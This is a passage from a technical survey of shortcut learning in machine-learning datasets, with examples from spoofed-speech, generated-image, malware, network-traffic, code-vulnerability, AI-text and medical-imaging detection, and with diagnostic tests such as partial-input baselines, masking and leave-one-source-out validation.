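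The organisers of a later challenge, ASVspoof 5, trimmed silence and evened out loudness in their test data. According to Rubio and colleagues, the training data kept the old imbalance, so adding it to the 2019 data made silence an even better clue during training. To test the effect, they put four seconds of silence before every test recording, both genuine and fake, and measured a weighted error score. For a modern detector trained on the 2019 data, the score rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. With both training sets it rose from 0.006 to about 0.10, so more data reduced the problem without removing it. The score hardly changed for a detector whose training included trimmed recordings, but it was already 0.203 before the silence was added.

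Other properties of a recording can mislead detectors in the same way. In *VeriSpoof* (2026), half a second of digital silence made 12.4 percent of genuine ASVspoof 5 recordings look fake to a model trained without such processing. Turning up the volume until the sound distorted did the same to 15.6 percent. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) identifies the voice as another shortcut. Synthesis programs often have a characteristic voice, and a detector can learn to recognise that voice instead of synthetic speech in general.

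### Planting a cue and measuring its effect

Trimming silence tests a cue already in the data, whereas Sahidullah and colleagues add one and measure how strongly a detector comes to rely on it. Their method needs only the detector's scores, so it works on black-box detectors, whose internal workings the tester cannot inspect.

They divide the 2019 dataset into four parts: genuine training, fake training, genuine test and fake test recordings. They then alter some parts and not others. For example, they might compress only the genuine training recordings as MP3 files. If they also compress the genuine test recordings, the cue keeps its meaning. If they compress the fake test recordings instead, the cue reverses. The equal error rates below are for an older type of detector with hand-designed audio features:

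| Alteration | Applied to every recording | Cue keeps its meaning | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 12.2% | 0.0% | 98–100% |
| Added noise | 23.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Telephone-style encoding | 8.7% | 0.4% | 79–82% |
| Equalised loudness | 8.2% | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

An error rate near 100 percent means the detector mislabeled almost every recording. AASIST, a more modern neural network, was just as easily misled by noise, with an error rate above 99 percent after the reversal. Its error rate was about 36 percent for reversed MP3 compression and only about 2 percent for reversed telephone-style encoding. The effect of a planted cue therefore depends on the detector as well as the data.

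An error rate does not show whether the scores of genuine recordings fell or those of fake ones rose. The researchers therefore model each score with a linear equation:

score = μ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + ε

Here y is 1 for genuine recordings and 0 for fake ones, μ is a baseline, and d is the gap between the classes when the cue carries no information. Δ₁ is 1 if the test recording was treated differently from the genuine training recordings, and 0 otherwise. Δ₂ is defined the same way for the fake training recordings, and ε covers everything else.

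When the cue keeps its meaning, a genuine test recording matches the genuine training recordings but not the fake ones, so its expected score is μ + d + β₂. A fake test recording's expected score is μ + β₁, so the gap between them is d + β₂ − β₁. Reversing the cue changes the gap to d + β₁ − β₂. The researchers treat the two effects as equal and opposite, with β₂ = β and β₁ = −β, so the gap is d + 2β when the cue keeps its meaning and d − 2β when it is reversed.

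For the older detector and MP3 compression, d was 0.287 and β was 0.513, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The gap is about 1.31 when the cue keeps its meaning and −0.74 when it reverses, so fake recordings then score higher than genuine ones. For loudness, β was only 0.002, so the gap stays at about 0.8. The equation is a rough summary, though. For telephone-style encoding, it gives a gap of 0.20 after the reversal, which means genuine recordings still score higher, yet the detector was wrong about 80 percent of the time.

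The method also works on unaltered data. The researchers measure a suspected cue in each recording, train a small classifier to predict the label from that cue alone, and enter the classifier's score into the equation. They add random terms for differences between speakers and between synthesis programs, making it a mixed-effects model. In the original 2019 data, the share of silence had a much larger effect on both detectors' scores than the noise level did. A more genuine-looking amount of silence went with higher scores for genuine recordings but lower scores for fake ones, so silence does not seem to push every score the same way.

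Sahidullah and colleagues also examined speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Recordings from the same session share a room and a microphone, so a system can match the recording conditions instead of the voice. A system tested on celebrity interviews had an equal error rate of 0.11 percent when each same-person pair came from a single session and different-person pairs differed in gender and country. The rate was 2.63 percent, about 24 times as high, when same-person pairs came from different sessions and different-person pairs shared gender and country.

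### Compression and size in generated pictures

Most photographs online are JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space and leave small marks in the image. Researchers who generate pictures for a dataset usually save them as PNG files, which keep all the detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found this mismatch in all six datasets of generated pictures they surveyed.

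The GenImage dataset combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight image generators. A detector trained on it recognised 80.5 percent of a set of genuine portraits as real when they had never been compressed, 94.8 percent after light JPEG compression, and 100 percent after heavy compression. Because the portraits were all genuine, compression could not have hidden any traces of a generator. The detector was evidently treating compression marks as a sign that a picture was real.

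Image size was a second shortcut, because each generator produces pictures of one fixed size while photographs vary in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were about as large as the generated pictures in their training data. For example, a detector trained on generated pictures of 128 by 128 pixels did well on most photographs but poorly on very small ones.

To remove both cues, Grommelt and colleagues selected photographs of similar size to the generated pictures and gave all the training images the same JPEG quality. They also balanced the subjects, so that both classes had as many pictures of each kind of object. They then trained detectors on one generator at a time and averaged their accuracy over all eight:

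| Detector | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The corrected detectors did better overall with less than a quarter as many training images, but accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on images from Wukong, a generator with the same image size. The original detectors had probably benefited from the shared size in that test, so the old benchmark overstated how well they would handle a new generator.

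*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also warns that this mismatch in compression can significantly distort a detector's results. Some later tests avoid it. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used one test set with every picture in an uncompressed format. In its other test sets, the fake pictures were generated from descriptions of the real ones, so that the subjects matched too.

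### App stores, code templates and simulated attacks

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 security papers from four leading conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90 percent of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and 73 percent at least partly used information that would not be available in practice, such as test data or samples from the future. Shortcuts were clearly present in 20 percent. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers often could not tell whether shortcuts were present when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

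The researchers then reproduced several systems to measure the effects. In a large public collection of Android apps, about 80 percent came from Google Play, but among the apps that at least ten virus scanners flagged, about 70 percent came from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore get harmless examples mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

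Arp and colleagues built one mixed dataset like this and another with both classes from Google Play. Each had 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. With the well-known Drebin feature set, a classifier missed 3.6 percent of the malware in the mixed dataset and 15.4 percent in the Google Play dataset. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because malware made up one-eleventh of the apps.

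One of the classifier's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so it had at least partly learned to identify the store an app came from. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to recognise, which could account for part of the difference.

Systems that identify programmers from their code have relied partly on unused template code. Researchers often test these systems on entries to a programming competition, where participants paste the same personal template into every solution, including code they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two such systems fell by 48 percent. After they retrained the systems without the unused code, accuracy was only 6 to 7 percent below the original, so the systems could learn real differences in style.

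Simulated attacks can also be unrealistically obvious. Kitsune is a research system that combines many neural networks to detect network intrusions. In a recording of a simulated infection, the number of packets changed sharply when the attack began. A rule based only on that number detected 99.6 percent of malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, while Kitsune detected 88.2 percent. The rule would probably work less well against a real infection, which would be a tiny part of normal traffic.

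### Three bytes that identified a VPN

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. One published neural network distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9 percent on a public dataset. The network read the first 784 bytes of each recorded session as numbers from 0 to 255.

Jacobs and colleagues examined the network with Trustee, a program that trains a small decision tree to imitate a larger model. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no checks. The tree for the VPN classifier reproduced all the network's decisions on the test data with only three checks, each on a single byte.

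The cause was a difference in how the sessions had been recorded. Sessions without a VPN began with an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines. About 90 percent of the VPN sessions had no such header, so their internet header, which describes each packet's length and type, started earlier. The same byte position therefore held unrelated information in the two classes:

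| Byte, counting from 0 | Most VPN sessions | Sessions without a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 43 | Part of the packet length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset, which helps reassemble split packets | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |

The tree relied on differences between the sessions that have nothing to do with whether someone is using a VPN. It first checked whether byte 49 was at most 17. In the VPN sessions this byte was nearly always 6 or 17, the numbers for the two most common internet protocols, TCP and UDP. In the other sessions it was an arbitrary part of a machine's address, and only two machines had a value of 17 or less. Checks on bytes 43 and 47 corrected the few remaining mistakes.

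The network had learned more than the tree captured. When the researchers replaced the three bytes in the VPN sessions with values typical of other traffic, the network's average recall stayed at 95.6 percent, because it could use other bytes. When they altered the first 128 bytes, recall fell to 55.5 percent, close to guessing. This change may also have removed some useful information, but the result shows that the network could do little with the remaining 656 bytes.

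Jacobs and colleagues also tested a classifier for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal the contents of its memory. The classifier had perfect precision and recall on held-out data, but that data contained only three Heartbleed examples, and the dataset as a whole showed only one pattern of the attack. The classifier recognised none of 1,000 new examples the researchers generated.

A network's layout can also create a shortcut. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) examined classifiers trained on traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and found that they relied on "time to live", a number in each packet that decreases at every router on its route. Almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same value because the campus network has a flat structure. After the researchers changed how they collected the data, the classifiers used a second shortcut,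 so the researchers had to change the collection again.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that much of the performance of encrypted-traffic classifiers still comes from shortcuts. The datasets can contain information about the recording itself and low-level protocol fields that give away the label.

### Buffer sizes and duplicated code

Vulnerability detectors read source code and predict whether it contains a security flaw. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for this task, on almost 40,000 pieces of code. Many of the flaws involved buffers, which are fixed areas of memory that a program can accidentally overfill. Some buffer sizes appeared almost only in safe code. Of the 116 examples with a buffer of size 32, 115 were safe, compared with 74 percent of all examples.

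An analysis of VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects flaws in code, suggested that it relied on combinations of numbers, brackets and commas. A much simpler classifier, which used only sequences of three symbols, detected 96.3 percent of the flaws at a false positive rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for VulDeePecker. VulDeePecker also received only the first 50 symbols of each example, with numbers replaced by generic names, which sometimes removed the information needed to tell whether the code was safe.

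Earlier vulnerability datasets also contained many duplicated functions and wrong labels, according to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). The paper introduced a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, which merged four collections and removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing, so that no vulnerable function from the training set could reappear in the test set.

According to *Security Is Relative* (2026), all the pretrained models tested on PrimeVul did far worse than before. Some models' F1 scores fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05. F1 combines the share of flaws a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Not all of the drop reflects shortcuts. Duplicates are leakage in the narrow sense, wrong labels can distort a score in either direction, and F1 also depends on how common flaws are in the test set.

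Changing code without changing what it does gives more direct evidence. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) made four such changes to a test set, including renaming variables and functions and adding code that never runs. The performance of one model, IVDetect, dropped by 61.2 to 82.5 percent. Renaming generally had the largest effect, although names don't affect whether code is safe.

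Such changes don't always make a model miss more flaws. The model in *LLMxCPG* (2025) found more of the flaws in PrimeVul, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct.

### Predictable writing and AI-text detectors

*Style as a Confound* (2026) evaluates 13 public detectors of AI-written text on academic writing by non-native English speakers. It divides the detectors into three groups. Some calculate simple statistics about how predictable each word is, others compare the probabilities that one or more language models give to the text, and the rest are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing.

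Predictable wording is a reasonable clue that text is AI-generated, because language models tend to choose likely words, but it can lead to false accusations against people writing in a second language, who often write predictably too. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors labelled a large proportion of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated but rarely misclassified texts by native speakers.

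Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software, disputed how much its product misjudges non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is Turnitin's finding about its own product, and it does not contradict the results for other detectors. The paper also reports concerns that detectors misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence it cites is anecdotal.

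False positives depend on the type of text as well as the writer. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research in which literature reviews were especially prone to them, presumably because they are formal and formulaic. In medical informatics, the false positive rate for human-written manuscripts reached about 8 percent in some types of journal.

A threshold that works on average can hide such differences. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of a collection of human-written texts, with equal numbers of encyclopedia articles, news stories and product reviews. It might flag 0.1 percent of the articles, 0.4 percent of the news stories and 2.5 percent of the reviews. A reviewer would then be 25 times as likely as an encyclopedia author to be falsely accused.

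*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), whose data collection ended in November 2026, found large differences of this kind among Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. It did not test non-native writers, but concludes that such a group needs its own threshold and test. It also recommends against basing a decision about an individual solely on a detector's result for a short text.

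## Can simple baselines reveal a shortcut in the data?

Müller and colleagues exposed the silence shortcut in fake-speech data with a small network that was given no speech. Before building the real classifier, a developer can run a similar test by withholding the information the task should require, training a simple classifier on what is left, and checking whether it beats chance.

Some related tests keep the whole input but change what the classifier has to predict. All of the tests below need only the collected data:

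| Test | The classifier receives | It predicts | A score above chance shows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial input | the input without a part the task requires | the usual label | the remaining part gives away the label |
| Metadata | facts about the recording, such as site and machine | the usual label | origin predicts the label |
| Masking | images with the relevant region blacked out | the usual label | the surroundings predict the label |
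| Source identity | the whole input | the source it came from | the input reveals its origin |
| Implausible label | the whole input | something the input can't plausibly show | the input contains indirect clues |

### Leaving out part of the input

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the partial-input test in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The developer chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new classifier from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The test needs a new classifier because one trained on whole inputs might fail only from unfamiliarity with the shortened examples.

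Natural language inference suits this test well because the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). To create SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true ("neutral") and one definitely false ("contradiction"). A simple text classifier that saw only the workers' sentences, the hypotheses, chose the right label 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label.

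The workers' habits explain much of this. Workers often contradicted a caption with words such as "nobody" or "sleeping", and they made neutral sentences longer by adding a reason or purpose. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

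Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. Their classifier clearly beat the most common label on six of them. These are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SPR | a program filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
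| SciTail | science exam questions | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The comparison matters because a classifier can score high by giving every pair the same label, which is all the hypothesis-only classifier learned to do on ADD-1, where its accuracy was 85.3 percent. On SPR, by contrast, the hypothesis-only classifier beat 80.6 percent, the best published result for systems that read both sentences.

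Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also predict the label from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may share some patterns.

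In some benchmarks, a model must name the step where an AI agent's failed run went wrong. A simple baseline for this task always names the last step and ignores everything the agent did. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), this baseline is almost always right on benchmarks where few failures have a real decisive step, because the labelled step is then usually the point where the agent gave up. On τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1 percent of failures. When the researchers scored only failures with a confirmed step, position was nearly useless for predicting it.

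For text with only one part, a developer can discard word order and keep word counts, as Wang and colleagues did for malicious prompts.

### Predicting the label from metadata

One simple baseline is a classifier trained only on metadata, the facts about how and where someone made a recording. If this classifier can predict the label, any model that can infer the same facts from the recording has a shortcut available.

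Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, used this test on research models that detect heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The data covered 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight Swedish hospitals. Different ECG machines might leave different patterns in the recordings, so the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on details such as the machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing.

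This is fairly strong evidence against a shortcut through those details. The test data included about 740 heart attacks among 12,743 visits, so an AUC estimated from them should be accurate to within about 0.02. But the result is not evidence about shortcuts through facts that the researchers did not include.

The researchers checked age and sex separately because they had first trained their networks to predict these from ECGs, which improved heart attack detection. The improvement would have been of little use if the networks had only learned to infer age and sex, which hospitals already know. The researchers therefore combined each network's prediction with the patient's actual age and sex in a logistic regression. For the best network, the AUC was 0.814 without the extra training and 0.850 after training on age, so the network had learned more than how to infer age and sex.

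A baseline score above chance is harder to interpret. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) predicted five conditions in a Spanish chest X-ray collection using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. Some of the information behind these scores is medically legitimate, since many diseases are more common in older people. An image classifier still has to beat these scores to show that the image adds anything.

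Metadata can also be missing or wrong. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, looked for the direction of the X-ray in a standard description field. The field contained the direction in only 56.5 percent of the files, and 2.9 percent of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. Such errors weaken the metadata classifier, but not an image classifier that can detect the direction from the image.

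### Masking the region that matters

The masking test applies the partial-input idea to images. The developer blacks out the region a doctor would examine, then trains and tests a classifier on what remains. Sourget and colleagues did this with 93,203 chest X-rays. They made five versions of the images: the whole image, the lungs alone, everything except the lungs, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their outline. The rectangle matters because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their size and shape.

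Networks did well on every version when they were trained and tested on the same one. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even for pneumonia with the whole rectangle blacked out, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the metadata.

For all five conditions, a network trained on whole images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs. Its exact scores are unreliable because masked images look unlike anything in its training data, but a network that relied mainly on the lungs should have shown the opposite pattern.

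Some of the remaining evidence was legitimate, since an enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid may show just outside the mask. To find out how much a doctor could still see, the researchers gave a radiology resident a small sample. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs. Although the resident had practised on only ten images and the networks had trained on thousands, a score this low makes it unlikely that ordinary signs of disease explain the networks' results.

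The same test gave reassuring results for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues used a collection of 1,345 photographs:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

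The networks were most accurate when the disc was visible and performed near chance when it was not. These figures give no evidence of a shortcut.

A network that relies on the right part of an image can still use the wrong feature. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. The researchers therefore slightly enlarged the visible area in only one class of images. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so the network appeared to use a larger disc as a sign of disease. The enlargement also added a rim of surrounding tissue, which the network may have used instead. In either case, it was using something other than the relation between cup and disc, and the masking test could not have revealed this.

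### Predicting the source

One can train a classifier to predict which source an input came from instead of its label. Torralba and Efros introduced this test for image collections in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They mixed photographs from 12 collections, and a simple classifier identified the correct collection far more often than chance.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with newer, much larger and more varied collections. A network identified which of three collections a new photograph came from 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They tried all 20 combinations of three collections from six, and accuracy exceeded 80 percent in 16.

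As a control, Liu and He also drew several fake "datasets" at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could only memorise individual training images, which did not help it classify new ones. A developer can use the same control to check that a high score reflects real differences between sources and not a mistake in the test, such as copies of an image in both the training and the test set.

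It is less clear what the networks recognised. Liu and He thought the networks had learned partly meaningful features. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 human experts averaged only 45.4 percent on the same three collections, while a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent. They trace much of the networks' success to the original size of the photographs. Resizing leaves marks that depend on a picture's original size, and networks could identify the collection from such marks even in computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. When the researchers grouped photographs by content instead, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance.

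Their grouping method relied on a network trained to ignore size and cropping, which may also miss some real differences in content. For a developer, the dispute mainly affects which fix to use. More consistent image processing could remove traces of image size, but not differences in what the photographs show. Until the developer fixes the problem, either one can reveal a photograph's source.

Knowing the source helps a classifier only if the label is more common in some sources than in others, as pneumonia was in the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied. The developer therefore needs to compare label rates across sources as well as run the source test.

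### Training on a label the input can't show

A developer who does not know which sources or machines to ask about can instead train a model to predict a label that has no plausible connection to the input. If the model succeeds, the data indirectly link the input to facts about the patient.

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used knee X-rays from a US osteoarthritis study to train networks that predicted whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The collection contained more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and the researchers ruled out "mere chance". Dartmouth Health calls the accuracy surprising, while a later article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls it moderate.

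The researchers attribute such predictions to differences between clinics and X-ray machines, among other things. For example, if people near one clinic eat more beans, a network that can identify the clinic can use it to predict who eats them. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Removing individual cues helped only slightly because, as Hill explained, the network then learned another cue that it had not used before.

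This test shows that the images contain hidden information about patients, but not that the information predicts the label the developer cares about. Patients at one clinic might have a different diet from patients at others but the same rate of arthritis. What counts as "implausible" is also a matter of judgement, because a knee X-ray may reveal a patient's sex or weight, and both could be related to diet even if the clinics don't differ.

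### A high score does not show that the model uses the shortcut

All these tests examine the data, or a small classifier trained on them, not the model a developer plans to use. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a high partial-input score reveals a cue in the data but does not show whether the full model relies on it. A model that reads both sentences might classify a pair correctly by comparing them, even if the hypothesis alone would have been enough. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out that the score also does not identify the cue.

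Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models which read both sentences still use cues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. One of the best two-sentence models of the time was right on 93.4 percent of the easy pairs and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

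The gap supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because the easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons. The word "animal" predicts entailment partly because a dog is an animal, which a model should know. The model also labelled most of the hard pairs correctly, so it must have used more than the cues the simple classifier found.

Changing the cue and observing how the full model responds gives stronger evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests models that judge where an agent's run went wrong by moving one cue in the run while leaving the error in place. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work that used altered examples to check whether inference models ignore the premise.

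### A low score does not rule out a shortcut

Two parts of an input can reveal the label together even when neither does so alone. Suppose a developer collects 400 emails, half of them phishing. The phishing emails mostly come from a program that either keeps the final full stop in both the subject line and the body or removes it from both. The harmless emails mostly have a full stop in only one of the two places:

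| Subject line | Body | Phishing | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | full stop | 90 | 10 |
| no full stop | no full stop | 90 | 10 |
| full stop | no full stop | 10 | 90 |
| no full stop | full stop | 10 | 90 |

Of the 200 emails with a full stop in the subject line, 100 are phishing. The same is true of the 200 without one, so this cue alone gives chance accuracy of 50 percent. The body's punctuation alone also gives 50 percent. But a classifier that uses both can predict phishing whenever they match and be right on 360 of the 400 emails, or 90 percent. Testing the subject line alone and the body alone would therefore miss the match between them.

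Feng and colleagues built a three-label version from SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. They chose the code words so that each occurred equally often with every label, but each pair identified one label. The code words therefore let a classifier predict every label if it saw both sentences, but didn't help if it saw only one.

They also found a weaker effect in the original data. A hypothesis-only version of BERT reached 70.1 percent accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, eliminating about 15 percent of the errors. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The classifier correctly chose "contradiction", apparently because children near a camera in the training captions were usually smiling, so it could reasonably guess the label without inferring it from the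 premise.

A baseline can also score low because it is too simple. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, uses wrong answers selected because a group of simple classifiers could not detect them. BERT then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues warn that filtering data this way may only make the data hard enough for the baselines to fail.

### Toolkits

Some software packages run many checks at once. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, which checks chest X-rays for printed text, unusual views and poor quality, and suggests images for a radiologist to review. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise frontal views. Its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the printed text from the test images, so the classifier had been relying partly on the text.

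*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo et al., 2026) combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts in embeddings. The user supplies the embeddings, the labels and a suspected cue, such as the patient's sex. Most of the methods check for signs that the embeddings contain information about the cue. Cajas and colleagues caution that finding such information does not show that a model relies on it.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 methods raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss the weakest artificial shortcut, which only 5 methods detected.

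On one set of real chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 methods flagged the patient's sex as a shortcut, depending on the network that produced the embeddings. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was 3 to 5 of 10. Even that may be too high, because another method also flagged all the shortcut-free data when embeddings had 512 dimensions, and at least one of the networks produces longer embeddings.

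## What does holding out whole sources reveal?

If the data come from several sources, a developer can train a classifier on all but one and test it on the one left out. This gives an estimate of how much accuracy the classifier will lose where a shortcut stops working. The baselines in the previous section can reveal a shortcut in the data, but they do not measure this loss.

### The leave-one-source-out test

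Suppose the data come from K sources, D₁ to D_K, such as K hospitals. For each source Dᵢ, the developer trains a classifier f₋ᵢ on all the other sources and tests it on Dᵢ. If M is the chosen measure, such as accuracy or AUC, the overall score is the average

[M(f₋₁, D₁) + M(f₋₂, D₂) + … + M(f₋K, D_K)] ÷ K.

The separate results are worth reporting too, because an average can hide one source where the classifier fails badly.

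Ordinary cross-validation uses the same steps, but the developer first divides the pool at random into parts, called folds. Every fold then contains examples from every source, so the test misses the same shortcuts as a single random split.

Machine learning researchers call the sources "domains" and the goal "domain generalization". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven collections of this kind, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine training methods under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, done carefully, performed as well as the best specialised methods.

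They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between versions of a classifier. If a developer tries 50 settings and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out source, that source has been used for development and the score will be too high. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which still uses DomainBed, avoids this by setting aside 20 percent of each training source and choosing the version with the best average accuracy on that data. This keeps the test fair, but the choice depends on in-distribution accuracy, which can favour a version that relies on a shortcut.

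### Does the estimate match a new hospital?

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) checked whether the test predicts how well a model performs at a new source. They combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained research models to recognise 16 diagnoses and the normal heart rhythm.

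They put one source aside to play the new hospital. Using only the other four, they estimated the AUC twice, once with random folds and once by holding out each source in turn. Then they trained a final classifier on all four and measured its actual AUC at the fifth. They repeated this for each source and calculated how far the estimates were from the actual results:

| Classifier | Average error, random folds | Average error, sources held out | Typical size of error, random folds | Typical size of error, sources held out |
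|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random folds overestimated the AUC for every type of classifier. Holding out sources gave estimates that were about right on average, but a single estimate could be far off. For the residual network, large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so the average error was close to zero even though the typical error was 0.137. Five hospitals are a small sample of all hospitals, and adding patients from the same five does not increase the number of hospitals sampled.

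Shortcuts do not fully explain the overestimates, because the sources also differed in patients' ages, in how common each diagnosis was and in how doctors or programs assigned the labels. But shortcuts were certainly available, since a network could identify an ECG's source with 96.9 percent accuracy, compared with 42.4 percent for always guessing the largest source.

With few sources, the test tends to underestimate the final classifier's performance. If there are three hospitals, each test classifier is trained on data from only two, while the final one is trained on data from all three and will probably be better. Leinonen and colleagues consider this error safer than an overestimate. They also point out that random folds are suitable when several hospitals develop a classifier for use only in those hospitals.

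### External validation and harder sources

In external validation, the developer tests the finished classifier at a site that contributed nothing to its development, as Zech and colleagues did with X-rays from Indiana. This measures the classifier that people will use, whereas the leave-one-source-out test measures K classifiers trained only for the test. However, testing at a single new site gives only one result.

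A lower score at a new site may also mean that its cases are harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, so the heads are harder to tell apart there, even for a program trained on that region.

To separate the two explanations, they trained a second model on a mixture that included some data from the new regions, and tested both models on those regions. The second model was 63.3 percent accurate and the first 49.6 percent. Since the test regions were the same, their difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point gap.

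The wheat photographs belong to a benchmark of ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different cameras, hospitals, countries, users or periods. In one of these datasets, research models trained to detect tumours in microscope slides were 93.2 percent accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3 percent accurate on images from another hospital. Unlike the wheat experiment, this comparison does not control for how difficult the images are.

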